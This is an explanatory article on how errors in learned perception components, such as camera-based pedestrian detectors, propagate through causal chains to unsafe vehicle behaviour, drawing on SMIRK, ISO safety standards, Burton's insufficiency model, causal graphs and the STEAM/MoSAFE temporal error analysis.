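# Causal models of how errors in learned components make systems unsafe

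## Learned components, hazards and causal graphs

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers train on data instead of programming line by line. Cars, industrial robots and driverless trains use such components to perceive their surroundings. All of these components make mistakes, most of which have no consequences, though a few lead to injury. To work out which mistakes matter, safety engineers draw causal models, which are diagrams whose arrows lead from the training data, through the weaknesses of the trained model and the conditions of use, to a wrong output, then to dangerous behaviour by the whole machine, and finally to harm. If engineers attach a probability to each step, they can also calculate, for example, how much a second sensor or better lighting would lower the risk.

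Most of the literature concerns automated driving, and its standard example is a camera-based pedestrian detector that feeds automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent. Emergency braking is standard on almost all light vehicles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a release of 24 November 2026 from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. But in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency therefore proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet stricter requirements that include braking for pedestrians.

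### A pedestrian detector, from data to brakes

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, publicly developed a system of this kind because researchers had no demonstrator with a complete safety file to study. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against putting it in a real car. Its radar detects an object ahead, and software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. Further checks compare the image with the training data and rule out implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes at full force only if the detection passes these checks.

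A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Borg and colleagues limited SMIRK's domain to a single-lane rural road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. A production car needs a far wider domain that includes night, rain and crowds.

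The detector is a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it images, compares its output with the correct answer, here a box around the pedestrian, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. No one programs in a description of what a pedestrian looks like. Borg and colleagues scripted 616 crossings and walks for each of eight simulated figures, 4,928 scenarios in all, and the simulator supplied the boxes.

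The team then divided the data by the pedestrian shown. The detector was trained on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual dress and a businessman. The developers used two more adults for their own tests. A businesswoman, a child and a construction worker appeared only in the verification data, which engineers from a separate company used to evaluate the finished model. The development data therefore contained no children. The team held back 27,843 development images, about a fifth of the total, to choose a confidence threshold. An output counts as a pedestrian when its score reaches 0.448. A lower threshold would detect more pedestrians but also produce more false detections.

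The targets are also numerical. Within 50 metres, the detector must miss no more than 7% of the pedestrians present (its false negative rate). In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. Test results only estimate these rates from a sample. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that even an accurate estimate may not match the rate for a particular car, because the true rate is an average over unlimited inputs and each car encounters a finite number.

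### Why examples stand in for a specification

Conventional safety engineering starts from a full description of what each component must do. Engineers refine the description step by step and check each refinement against the one above it, so that an assessor can trace a line of code back to the danger it guards against. ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, relies on this procedure. Engineers cannot refine the description of a pedestrian detector very far. "Identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement, but Salay and colleagues argue that people can define a human category like "pedestrian" only partly by rules and need examples for the rest. The training set supplies these examples, but it is necessarily incomplete and may contain few of the rare situations in which safety is at stake.

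*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what the phrase "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. SMIRK's developers had to settle each of these questions. They required detection of upright pedestrians only, so a person lying on the road falls outside the specification, and the car could run that person over even if the detector met every target.

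Partial rules are still useful. Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, and SMIRK's common-sense checks work the same way. However, a low error on the training set does not verify the component against a specification. Training makes the model agree with its examples as far as the network and the learning method allow, but it does not establish whether the examples were the right ones.

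### Error, hazardous behaviour, hazard and harm

An error is an output of the component that deviates from the correct value. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the whole system, such as not braking, that can cause harm in some situations. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the system's behaviour, but two standards describe that behaviour differently. Under ISO 26262, as Salay and colleagues quote it, the cause is *malfunctioning* behaviour. In the draft of a newer companion standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2021), the cause is *hazardous* behaviour, whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

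SMIRK's developers identified two hazards, one for each way of getting the braking decision wrong.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The detector finds nobody although a person is there | The detector reports a person where there is a traffic cone |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake | The car brakes at full force |
| Hazard | A car closing on a person at undiminished speed | A car stopping abruptly for no reason |
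| Possible harm | The car injures the pedestrian | A sudden stop injures people in this car or the one behind |

Each step can occur without the next. At 70 km/h a car covers 19.4 metres a second, so it is about 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the four-second warning begins, and a camera taking ten frames a second delivers about forty images before impact. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one image, the car travels less than two metres before the next. Some errors do not affect safety at all. Borg and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they jointly cover. In one image the overlap was 0.3, probably because a stray pixel of the pedestrian had stretched the true box downwards. The detection was scored as a false positive, although braking for the person in that box would have been right.

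The later steps depend on people as well as machines. A detector's error rate doesn't measure how severe the consequences of an error are or how well a driver can control them. The developers rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe but hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

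### The fault-error-failure chain

Engineers had terms for such sequences long before learned components were used in road vehicles. Most safety analysis still uses the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

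Suppose a programmer leaves out a minus sign in the part of the time-to-collision code that handles people walking towards the car. The fault stays dormant as long as pedestrians only cross from the side. When one walks towards the car, the fault becomes active and produces an error, which is a wrong time in memory. The error propagates when the software uses that time to rule out an imminent collision and so never checks the camera. The car does not brake, which is the failure.

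In this scheme, the chain repeats at each level, because the failure of one component acts as a fault for whatever receives its output. A detector that misses a person has failed as a component, but at the level of the car the miss is an internal error, which may not make the car fail. The word "error" is used in this second sense when it describes a detector's output. Many errors never become failures. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether one does depends on the system's redundancy, deliberate or accidental, and on whether the system ever needs the corrupted part of its state.

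### When nothing is broken

Even without the dropped minus sign, the detector can miss a child because no child appeared in its training data. The code is correct, the camera is clean, and the processor executes every multiplication as designed. Functional safety under ISO 26262 concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the intended function is safe. The finished companion standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases like this one, where the intended function itself causes the hazard. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret a situation, and it specifically mentions emergency interventions. It leaves hardware and software faults to ISO 26262 and cyberattacks to other standards.

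The older chain of fault, error and failure may not have needed extending. A training set with no examples of children causes errors, so it fits the 2004 definition of a fault, and Avižienis and colleagues already allowed for faults in the specification. In 2017, Salay and colleagues classed defects in the training set as faults. They saw nothing new in how a learned component fails, because a wrong output is the same kind of failure whether or not the component was learned. ISO (2022) acknowledges that the insufficiencies it describes could be considered systematic faults, but justifies a separate standard by arguing that the remedies differ.

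A programmer can fix a missing minus sign by restoring it, but a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians has no such line to correct. Its developers can add data, retrain and retest it, but they will still expect some errors, so they need to know how often errors occur, under what conditions, and how the rest of the car handles them. Burton adapts the chain of fault, error and failure to this situation by replacing the fault with an insufficiency, a weakness of the model that certain inputs expose. He traces the insufficiency back to causes such as gaps in the training data. An error becomes a failure when later processing does not compensate for it well enough and an unsafe action can follow.

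### Causal graphs

The arrows in Avižienis and colleagues' chain are meant to be causal, but only in a generic sense, and engineers need variables and probabilities to do calculations. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, without loops. A variable's direct causes are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Its mechanism is the rule for how it depends on those causes, usually a table of conditional probabilities.

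Consider encounters in which a pedestrian is on a collision course, on roads that the car also uses after dark. Let L be the light (dim or bright), E whether the detector misses the pedestrian, B whether the car fails to brake, and H whether the pedestrian comes to harm. The simplest graph is a line, L → E → B → H. It lets an engineer write the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each mechanism:

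P(L, E, B, H) = P(L) · P(E | L) · P(B | E) · P(H | B)

A full table for four yes-or-no variables needs fifteen separate numbers, while the product needs seven, each describing something an engineer can investigate on its own.

In this example with invented values, one encounter in ten happens in dim light. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians in dim light and 4% in bright light, or 5.6% overall. After a miss, the car still brakes half the time, for example because later frames correct the mistake. Without a miss, it fails to brake 1% of the time. Failure to brake leads to harm in 30% of cases, and braking always prevents harm. The car therefore fails to brake in 3.7% of encounters, and harm occurs in about 1.1%.

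Engineers can also use the graph to predict the effects of changes. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, which cuts every arrow into X and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. If a city lights every road, do(L = bright), misses fall to 4% and harm falls to about 9 per thousand. If a test engineer blanks the detector's output in a simulator, do(E = miss), the car fails to brake in half of the encounters, regardless of the light. An engineer can also replace one mechanism with another. Better tracking that cut failures to brake after a miss from 50% to 25% would reduce harm to about 7 per thousand, a larger reduction than street lighting achieves with these numbers.

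Causing an event differs from observing it because causing it cuts the arrows into that event in the causal graph. Someone who *observes* a miss should raise the probability of dim light from 10% to 36%, because misses are more common in the dark. Someone who *causes* a miss learns nothing about the light, so the probability stays at 10%. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, make the same point with constructed data on a camera detector's errors (E) and the luminance of the object (L). The data alone cannot determine which way the arrow runs, because P(L) · P(E | L) and P(E) · P(L | E) are the same joint distribution. Determining the direction requires knowledge of how cameras work. Gansch and colleagues therefore prefer to take a graph's structure from experts. They prefer to take the probabilities from data,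 because experts' numerical estimates are prone to bias.

Omitting an arrow also makes a claim, often a stronger one than drawing an arrow does. Leaving out the arrow from light to harm in the graph above means assuming that darkness hurts pedestrians only through its effect on the detector. This is doubtful, because a driver who might have braked in time also sees less at night. Adding the arrow L → H changes the last factor to P(H | B, L) and raises the number of probabilities needed from seven to nine. It also makes light a confounder, a common cause of failed braking and harm, so simply comparing encounters with and without braking would be misleading.

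### Assurance arguments

An assurance argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe, with its evidence and assumptions stated openly. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on something an assessor can inspect. Borg and colleagues built one for SMIRK, following a University of York method that prescribes 34 documents and results. Their main claim is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They break this into two requirements, that SMIRK recognises pedestrians and that it rejects objects unlike anything in the training data. The supporting evidence consists of inspection records, tests of the detector on the verification images, and 38 simulated scenarios. The car should brake in 25 of these scenarios but not in the other 13. The team chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of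 conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurs at least once.

The arrows in an assurance argument run from evidence to claim, while those in a causal graph run from cause to effect. Confusing the two makes much evidence look stronger than it is. Low error on the verification images is evidence about P(E | L), and in SMIRK's case only for bright light, but it is not evidence about P(B | E). The simulated scenarios do address P(B | E), but they record only whether the car hits the figure and at what speed, not the resulting injury. Even together, these results do not prove anything that holds for every input a car will meet. Burton calls the step from measured properties to actual safety an inductive "leap of faith" that should be kept as small as possible. Its size depends on which links between data and harm engineers have tested, and how directly.

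## From training data to a wrong output

The graph L → E → B → H starts with the light and takes the detector as given. An engineer can use it to work out how often the detector misses people in the dark, but not why, and so cannot tell whether more night-time images would help. Burton's causal model adds the earlier steps, in which a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves the trained model with a weakness, called an insufficiency. Engineers usually infer an insufficiency from the errors it is meant to explain, and researchers disagree about whether it belongs in the graph.

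### Burton's chain, step by step

Burton's model describes supervised learning, which is how SMIRK's developers trained their detector. Consider a detector that misses a child at the kerb.

The chain begins with causes, which Burton places in the training data or in the architecture (the size and arrangement of the network). His examples also include the environment: developers may know too little about the inputs the component will receive, people may be unable to check its answers on enough cases (a lack of "scalable oversight"), or conditions may change after training (distribution shift). In the example of the child, suppose nobody listed children among the pedestrians to photograph, so the training set shows only adults.

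A network trained on that set may fit adult proportions and respond weakly to a shorter figure. This weakness is the insufficiency, a property of the trained model that persists even when the car is parked, much as a programming fault can lie dormant.

The triggering condition is the feature of the situation that exposes the insufficiency, here the presence of a child. It can be ordinary, and sometimes it requires several features together, as when the detector recognizes children in full view but misses one half hidden by a parked car. The triggering condition leads to the error, in which the child's score stays below the threshold and the detector reports an empty road.

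Post-processing is the last stage that can stop the error within what Burton calls the ML system, which includes the trained model and the software that handles its output. That software can suppress outputs for images unlike the training data, repeat the calculation by another method, or check whether a result is plausible. Which of these helps depends on the error. SMIRK's checks can only reject detections, so they prevent some ghost braking but cannot detect a child that the detector missed. Correcting a miss requires another source of information, such as radar data, which Burton suggests using to mark areas of the image where the detector may have overlooked something.

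An error that gets past these checks and can lead to an unsafe action counts as a system failure. Burton excludes errors caused by broken hardware or programming mistakes, which ISO 26262 covers.

The chain also applies to components that don't use cameras. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examine a learned component that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. If all the training data came from new batteries, an old battery could trigger a wrong estimate, which can lead to overcharging, overheating and, in the extreme, a self-sustaining rise in temperature that can destroy the battery. Their design includes a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to this outcome. They caution that such a monitor relieves the learned component of its safety requirements only if the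 monitor can intervene for every way the component can fail.

Engineers can work along the chain in either direction. They can list the insufficiencies a model might have and look for the causes and consequences of each, or they can start from a failure found in testing and trace it back. Design measures act on the causes, and measures during operation stop the errors that remain. Burton also has engineers record what would weaken each measure. For instance, a plan to balance the training set may fail because images of some groups are hard to obtain.

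### Three rows of the pedestrian table

Burton applies this analysis to a pedestrian detector in a table, from which these three rows come:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
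| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity of the network to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Distribution shift | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The child's case belongs in the top row because the developers' description of a pedestrian was incomplete and nobody could check enough of the model's answers to notice. The design remedy is a training set that represents all the relevant groups. Developers can measure progress by how much of the operational design domain the data covers.

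The middle row concerns a detector that finds a person in one image but misses the same person in a nearly identical one because of slight sensor noise. Adversarial training adds images altered slightly to fool the network to the training data, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size would change the output for a given image.

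The bottom row covers changes in the world after training, such as a town installing a new type of bollard that the detector reports as a person. Burton lists no measure during design for this row, presumably because developers cannot photograph objects that do not exist yet. The car can still check during operation whether an image looks unlike anything in the training set.

Insufficiencies with the same name can need different remedies, because the remedy depends on the cause. "Lack of generalisation" is paired with a balanced training set in one row of the table and with no measure during design in another. In the robustness row, the cause and the insufficiency are hard to tell apart. Burton defines robustness as resilience to slight changes in the input, so sensitivity to such changes is another description of missing robustness. The table also has no column for triggering conditions,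 although they are a separate step in the chain, so engineers who use it have to add conditions such as the child, the sensor noise and the bollard themselves.

### The 2024 specification for road vehicles

Burton ended his paper by proposing that the standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, refer to a causal model of safety. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, contains such a model. According to the document's introduction, the model is used to explain the sources of insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. Clause 6.7 covers a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

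*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the testing company UL Solutions, illustrates the chain with an example. Because of a gap in the specification, the training set contains no pictures of a certain kind of animal. When one appears on the road, which is the triggering condition, the model misses or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it. These steps are in the same order as Burton's.

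The sources differ somewhat in the classes of cause they identify. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, trace a model's insufficiencies to its data, its design or the specification of its requirements. Skoglund and colleagues name the same three places to look for the root cause of an error. Burton's chain contains only the data and the architecture. His table lists under-specification as a cause, but he leaves whether the requirements are adequate to a separate argument.

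The standards also use the word "insufficiency" more broadly than Burton's chain does. Mickle and Nelson quote the definition in the 2022 standard on intended functionality, which counts a gap in the specification as an insufficiency. In Burton's chain, such a gap is a cause, and the insufficiency is the weakness it produces in the model. Two engineers who agree on all the facts about the animal can therefore still disagree about which one is the insufficiency.

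It is useful to treat the specification as a separate cause because some gaps exist before anyone has chosen a learning method. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical automated car that passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do because its specification omits areas that the car cannot see into. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Conventionally programmed software built to the same specification would have the same gap. If the software is learned, one remedy is to require that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

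The specification also covers more kinds of fault and component than Burton's model. It includes random hardware errors and systematic errors in the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It also includes components such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which the 2022 standard does not cover. However, it leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, object that the specification assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the component. They argue that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over.

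Both causal models may be too narrow for AI systems that consist of more than a trained model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, look for causes in data and models, and also in software tools, the operating environment, attacks, human and organisational processes, and governance. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. An engineer could call this a gap in the requirements, but deleting the old procedure would help, while retraining the language model might not.

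### When naming an insufficiency adds information

Suppose a detector often misses children in tests. Its developers conclude that it has an insufficiency in recognising children, then cite that insufficiency to explain the misses. Their explanation adds nothing to the test results. Some definitions in use encourage this circular reasoning. Mickle and Nelson describe an insufficiency of an AI component as a "systematic safety-related error", which makes it a kind of error instead of a cause of errors. Skoglund and colleagues say a performance insufficiency occurs when a system fails in unanticipated situations because of technical limitations, which means nobody can find the insufficiency before the failure.

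Gansch and colleagues compare two models of the same perception system, using constructed numbers. The system has two sensors, each with its own recognition software, and it rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. One model is a fault tree, a diagram in which yes-or-no events combine through AND and OR gates to produce a failure. In this tree, triggering conditions activate an insufficiency in each sensor, and the active insufficiency has its own node. The other model is a causal graph, which leaves these nodes out. Gansch and colleagues argue that the nodes are not real causes. They help express probabilities in a fault tree, but a causal graph can hold the same probabilities in the table for each sensor.

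In the fault tree, for example, one sensor's insufficiency becomes active only if traffic is dense *and* the object is far away. In the causal graph, that sensor's table gives a miss rate of 6.4% when both conditions hold, 0.8% when traffic is dense but the object is close, and less than 0.6% in all other combinations. The AND gate appears in the table as one entry much larger than the rest. The table also shows that the sensor detects most objects even when both conditions hold and misses a few when neither does, which a strict AND gate cannot express.

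Leaving the node out also means engineers don't have to invent numbers for it. Testers can record the traffic, the distance and the output, but not whether an insufficiency was active. A miss rate of 6.4% could mean that the insufficiency is active in 10% of these encounters and causes a miss in 64% of those, or that it is active in 64% and causes a miss in 10% of those, and counting misses cannot show which is true.

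The hospital scheme proposed in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) also has no separate category for the underlying weakness. Reviewers of clinical AI failures would record a trigger, the process that produced the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action. In one case, these might be missing patient data, an invented clinical detail, a patient rated less urgent than they were, and a redesigned workflow. The weakness appears only in the definition of the trigger, as what the trigger reveals.

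The argument for keeping the insufficiency is that it can help engineers predict errors. Burton wants insufficiencies to be properties of the model that engineers can measure directly, and some are. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are correct detections, and engineers can measure a shortfall before anyone knows which streets will cause trouble. They can also measure how much an image can change before the detector's output becomes wrong. Without running the detector, they can find out that its training set contains no children. This gives them reason to expect misses that nobody has yet seen, and tests can prove them wrong. If the detector finds children as reliably as adults, it does not have the suspected insufficiency, even though its training set contained no children.

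The two sides also partly mean different things by "insufficiency". The node that Gansch and colleagues delete represents an event that may or may not occur in a given encounter, while Burton means a lasting property of the trained model. Gansch and colleagues are right that engineers studying a single trained model with known error rates can build this property into the table of probabilities without losing anything, because it never varies in that case.

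The property does vary between versions of a model, and engineers may not know whether the version in front of them has it. Suppose the developers consider it equally likely that a new model has or lacks a weakness for children. With the weakness it misses 40% of children, and without it 4%. A graph without the node contains the average, 22%, which is the correct forecast for one child. Now suppose that two cars running this model each meet a child. Multiplying the averages gives a 4.8% chance that both miss. But the cars share the model, so either both have the weakness or neither does:

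P(both miss) = 0.5 × 0.40² + 0.5 × 0.04² ≈ 8.1%

For the same reason, one miss should raise the predicted chance of missing the next child from 22% to 37%. Developers who leave out the node can make the same update by re-estimating the table after each test, provided they remember that every car in the fleet shares it.

The node also helps engineers plan changes. Gansch and colleagues' graph shows which conditions to strengthen the recognition software against, such as dense traffic combined with a largely hidden object. But it has no arrow from the training data to the sensor, so an engineer cannot use it to predict whether extra images or a larger network would help more. A graph that covers several versions of the model, with the training data as a cause and a measured weakness as its effect, could help make that prediction.

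Appearing in a table is not enough reason to give a name like "lack of robustness" its own node in a causal model. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models the errors of automated driving systems, uses single-line arrows for causation and double-line arrows for logical implication. The same distinction would help with Burton's table. If sensitivity to small changes and lack of robustness are the same property, the link between them is not causal, and neither can be changed while the other stays the same.

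### Why shares of blame exceed 100%

In Burton's chain, an error needs both a weakness and a trigger, so removing either one prevents it. In the first example with dim and bright roads, 1,000 of every 10,000 encounters are in dim light. The detector misses 200 pedestrians in those and 360 in the other 9,000. If it worked as well in dim light as in bright light, it would miss only 40 of the 1,000. The other 160 of the 200 misses require both dim light and the detector's weakness in it.

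| | Total misses | Misses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 560 | 0 |
| Retraining removes the weakness | 400 | 160 |
| Street lighting removes the darkness | 400 | 160 |
| Both | 400 | 160 |

If a factor's share of the blame is the fraction of errors that would disappear without it, the weakness and the darkness are each responsible for 100% of these 160 misses. The shares add up to 200% because each miss counts toward both factors. They would have to add up to 100% only if each miss had a single necessary cause.

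The same thing happens with several triggers. Gansch and colleagues calculate the *risk reduction worth* of each trigger, which is the probability of a failure divided by the probability that remains once the trigger is gone. In their fault tree, the value is infinite for both dense traffic and distant objects, because the failure becomes impossible without either one. If R is the risk reduction worth, the share of failures that removing the trigger would prevent is 1 − 1/R. Converting their results in this way gives:

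| Trigger | Share in the fault tree | Share in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Small object | 64% | 33% |
| Largely hidden object | 29% | 17% |
| Dense traffic | 100% | 72% |
| Distant object | 100% | 57% |
| Sum | 293% | 179% |

The shares calculated from interventions in the causal graph are lower because the sensors can miss objects even without the listed triggers, but they still add up to far more than 100%. A manager who divided a safety budget in proportion to these shares would count overlapping benefits more than once.

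### Retraining the model or restricting its use

Because the shares of blame overlap, a large share is not by itself a reason to choose one measure over another. In the example with dim roads, the darkness and the detector each caused all 160 misses, so their shares don't show which to fix. The choice depends on how completely each measure would work, what it would cost and what else it would change.

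Most measures work only partly, and then the benefit of each depends on whether the other is in place. Suppose retraining removes 70% of the 160 extra misses in the dark, and new street lamps reach 80% of the dark encounters. Retraining alone prevents 112 misses, and lighting alone prevents 128. Together they prevent about 150, leaving 160 × 0.3 × 0.2, or roughly 10. Once the lamps are in place, retraining prevents only about 22 more. If the lamps cost less than retraining, the developers may do better to install them and spend the rest of their money on the 360 misses in bright light, which neither measure affects.

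Unlike lighting the roads, restricting the operational design domain leaves pedestrians in dim light. If the system must switch off in those conditions, its record no longer includes the 1,000 dark encounters or any of the 200 misses, but a human driver or another vehicle now has to avoid the pedestrians. The restriction improves safety only if that driver or vehicle does better than the system would have.

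Restriction also requires a trigger that engineers know about and that the car can recognise in time. Darkness is one example. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a stop-sign detector in which an earlier step can reject images with too little light or too much noise, after which the vehicle can enter a safe state. Restriction does not work when the trigger is a child, because no one can keep children away from ordinary city streets, and a car that fails to recognise children cannot reliably switch off when one appears. In such cases the developers have to retrain the model, add another sensor or limit the car's speed wherever children are likely.

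Retraining can help with triggers that nobody has identified. If a detector misses children because it responds weakly to all short figures, it may also miss people in wheelchairs. Training it on a wide range of short figures could correct both errors, whereas a rule about school zones would address only the error engineers had noticed. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to look for the insufficiency behind a set of errors, even if they leave it out of their graph.

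However, retraining can change the network's response to every input, including those it used to handle correctly. Pan and colleagues warn that changing the model may invalidate test results from an earlier configuration, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. Restricting the system's operating conditions doesn't change the model, so earlier results for the conditions still allowed continue to apply.

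Burton expects that developers of many applications will not be able to make a convincing safety argument unless they narrow the range of situations in which the function is used or accept that it will sometimes be unavailable. Hawkins explains that, under the 2024 specification, developers must tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the component meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs, so that those engineers can add protection elsewhere.

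The two measures can also follow one another. Nolte and colleagues argue that, in severe cases, a manufacturer with a good safety culture must be able to ground its whole fleet until it has dealt with a newly discovered problem. The manufacturer can likewise impose a narrower restriction, such as a temporary ban on night driving, before a new model is ready, and lift it once the retrained detector has passed its tests in the dark.

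## From a wrong output to unsafe behaviour

Neither retraining a detector nor restricting its use removes every error. In the graph L → E → B → H, the consequences of the remaining errors depend on P(B | E), the probability that the car fails to brake given what the detector reported. The earlier example treated a miss as a single event and set this probability at 50% after a miss. But a detector reports many times a second, and a car rarely acts on one report alone, so whether it brakes in time depends on the number, size and timing of the errors.

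### Why one miss is rarely enough

If a car's camera takes ten images a second and its detector misses a pedestrian in one image but finds her in the next, the car brakes a tenth of a second late. Many automated cars would avoid this delay because they have a tracker, a program that follows each object from image to image and still treats the object as present when the detector briefly misses it.

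*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. Thirteen misses in a row therefore cause no crash in this scenario.

The size of an error also matters. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled a car that always braked 14% less than its software required. It overshot its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because the software kept recalculating how hard to brake and made up the difference. With braking cut by half, the overshoot was still under two metres, and the car had five metres to spare.

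Like long runs of misses, repeated position errors can be dangerous. *The missing link* (2021), an earlier paper that Czarnecki and Kuwajima also co-wrote, describes a car turning left across oncoming traffic. If the detector repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position slightly wrong, the car can misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn in front of it, even though the detector detected the vehicle in every image.

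### Error sequences and error patterns

The 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) links insufficiencies and triggering conditions to hazardous behaviour, but it has no vocabulary for errors that unfold over time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima provide one in the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM).

A *hazardous error sequence* is a specific series of errors that results from an insufficiency and causes hazardous behaviour, such as misses in frames 20 to 45 of one approach to a stopped car. A *hazardous error pattern* describes a set of such sequences, for example "at least 24 misses within 56 frames". A *hazardous behaviour pattern* describes a set of hazardous vehicle behaviours, for example "at least two seconds without braking during the approach". Engineers need patterns because there are too many sequences to list. If each of 56 frames can be a hit or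 a miss, there are about 72 quadrillion possible sequences.

A sequence of errors in one component can also cause a sequence of errors in a later one. For example, a series of missed detections can make the car's prediction of traffic wrong for a while, which makes its planned route wrong, and the car then fails to brake.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a driving scenario by two properties: whether they affect the input to the sensors, and whether they affect the chance that hazardous behaviour ends in harm. For a camera-equipped car that fails to brake, the four classes look like this:

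| | Affects the camera image | Does not affect the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects whether failing to brake causes harm** | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| **Does not affect whether failing to brake causes harm** | The colour of the obstacle | The colour of the car's seats |

Engineers can ignore conditions like the seats. They need the top row to judge how severe a braking failure would be, and the left column to estimate how often the detector will err. The left column includes every triggering condition, but not every condition in it is a trigger. For example, the colour of an obstacle may or may not have caused a particular miss.

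Conditions in the top left cell need the most care because they can be common causes of both error and harm. For example, heavy rain can both blur the camera image and lengthen the stopping distance. An engineer who multiplied the average miss rate by the average chance of a crash after a miss would underestimate the risk, because misses would be most common when the car needed the most distance to stop.

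### Working backwards from a crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method, MoSAFE, starts with the crash and works back to the detector. In their case study, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. If the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it stops after 15 seconds, five metres short of the vehicle.

First, the engineers model the intended behaviour, without any errors, and check that it is safe. At a distance d from the stopped vehicle and a speed v, the car needs a deceleration of

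a = v² / (2(d − 5))

to stop five metres short. The modelled car applies this deceleration, up to its limit of 8 m/s².

Next, they interrupt the braking. During an interruption the modelled car behaves as if the road were clear and accelerates at up to 1 m/s². Interruptions can differ in number, length and timing, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that one continuous interruption can always replace several and produce a harder impact. Two interruptions totalling four seconds led to a crash at 6 m/s in their example, and a single well-timed one of 2.39 seconds did the same. The engineers therefore need to calculate only the worst single interruption for each total duration:

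| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (lowest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 (highest) |

These durations define the hazardous behaviour patterns. The approach is divided into 150 time steps of a tenth of a second each. A crash requires at least 19 steps without braking, and a crash of the highest severity requires at least 36.

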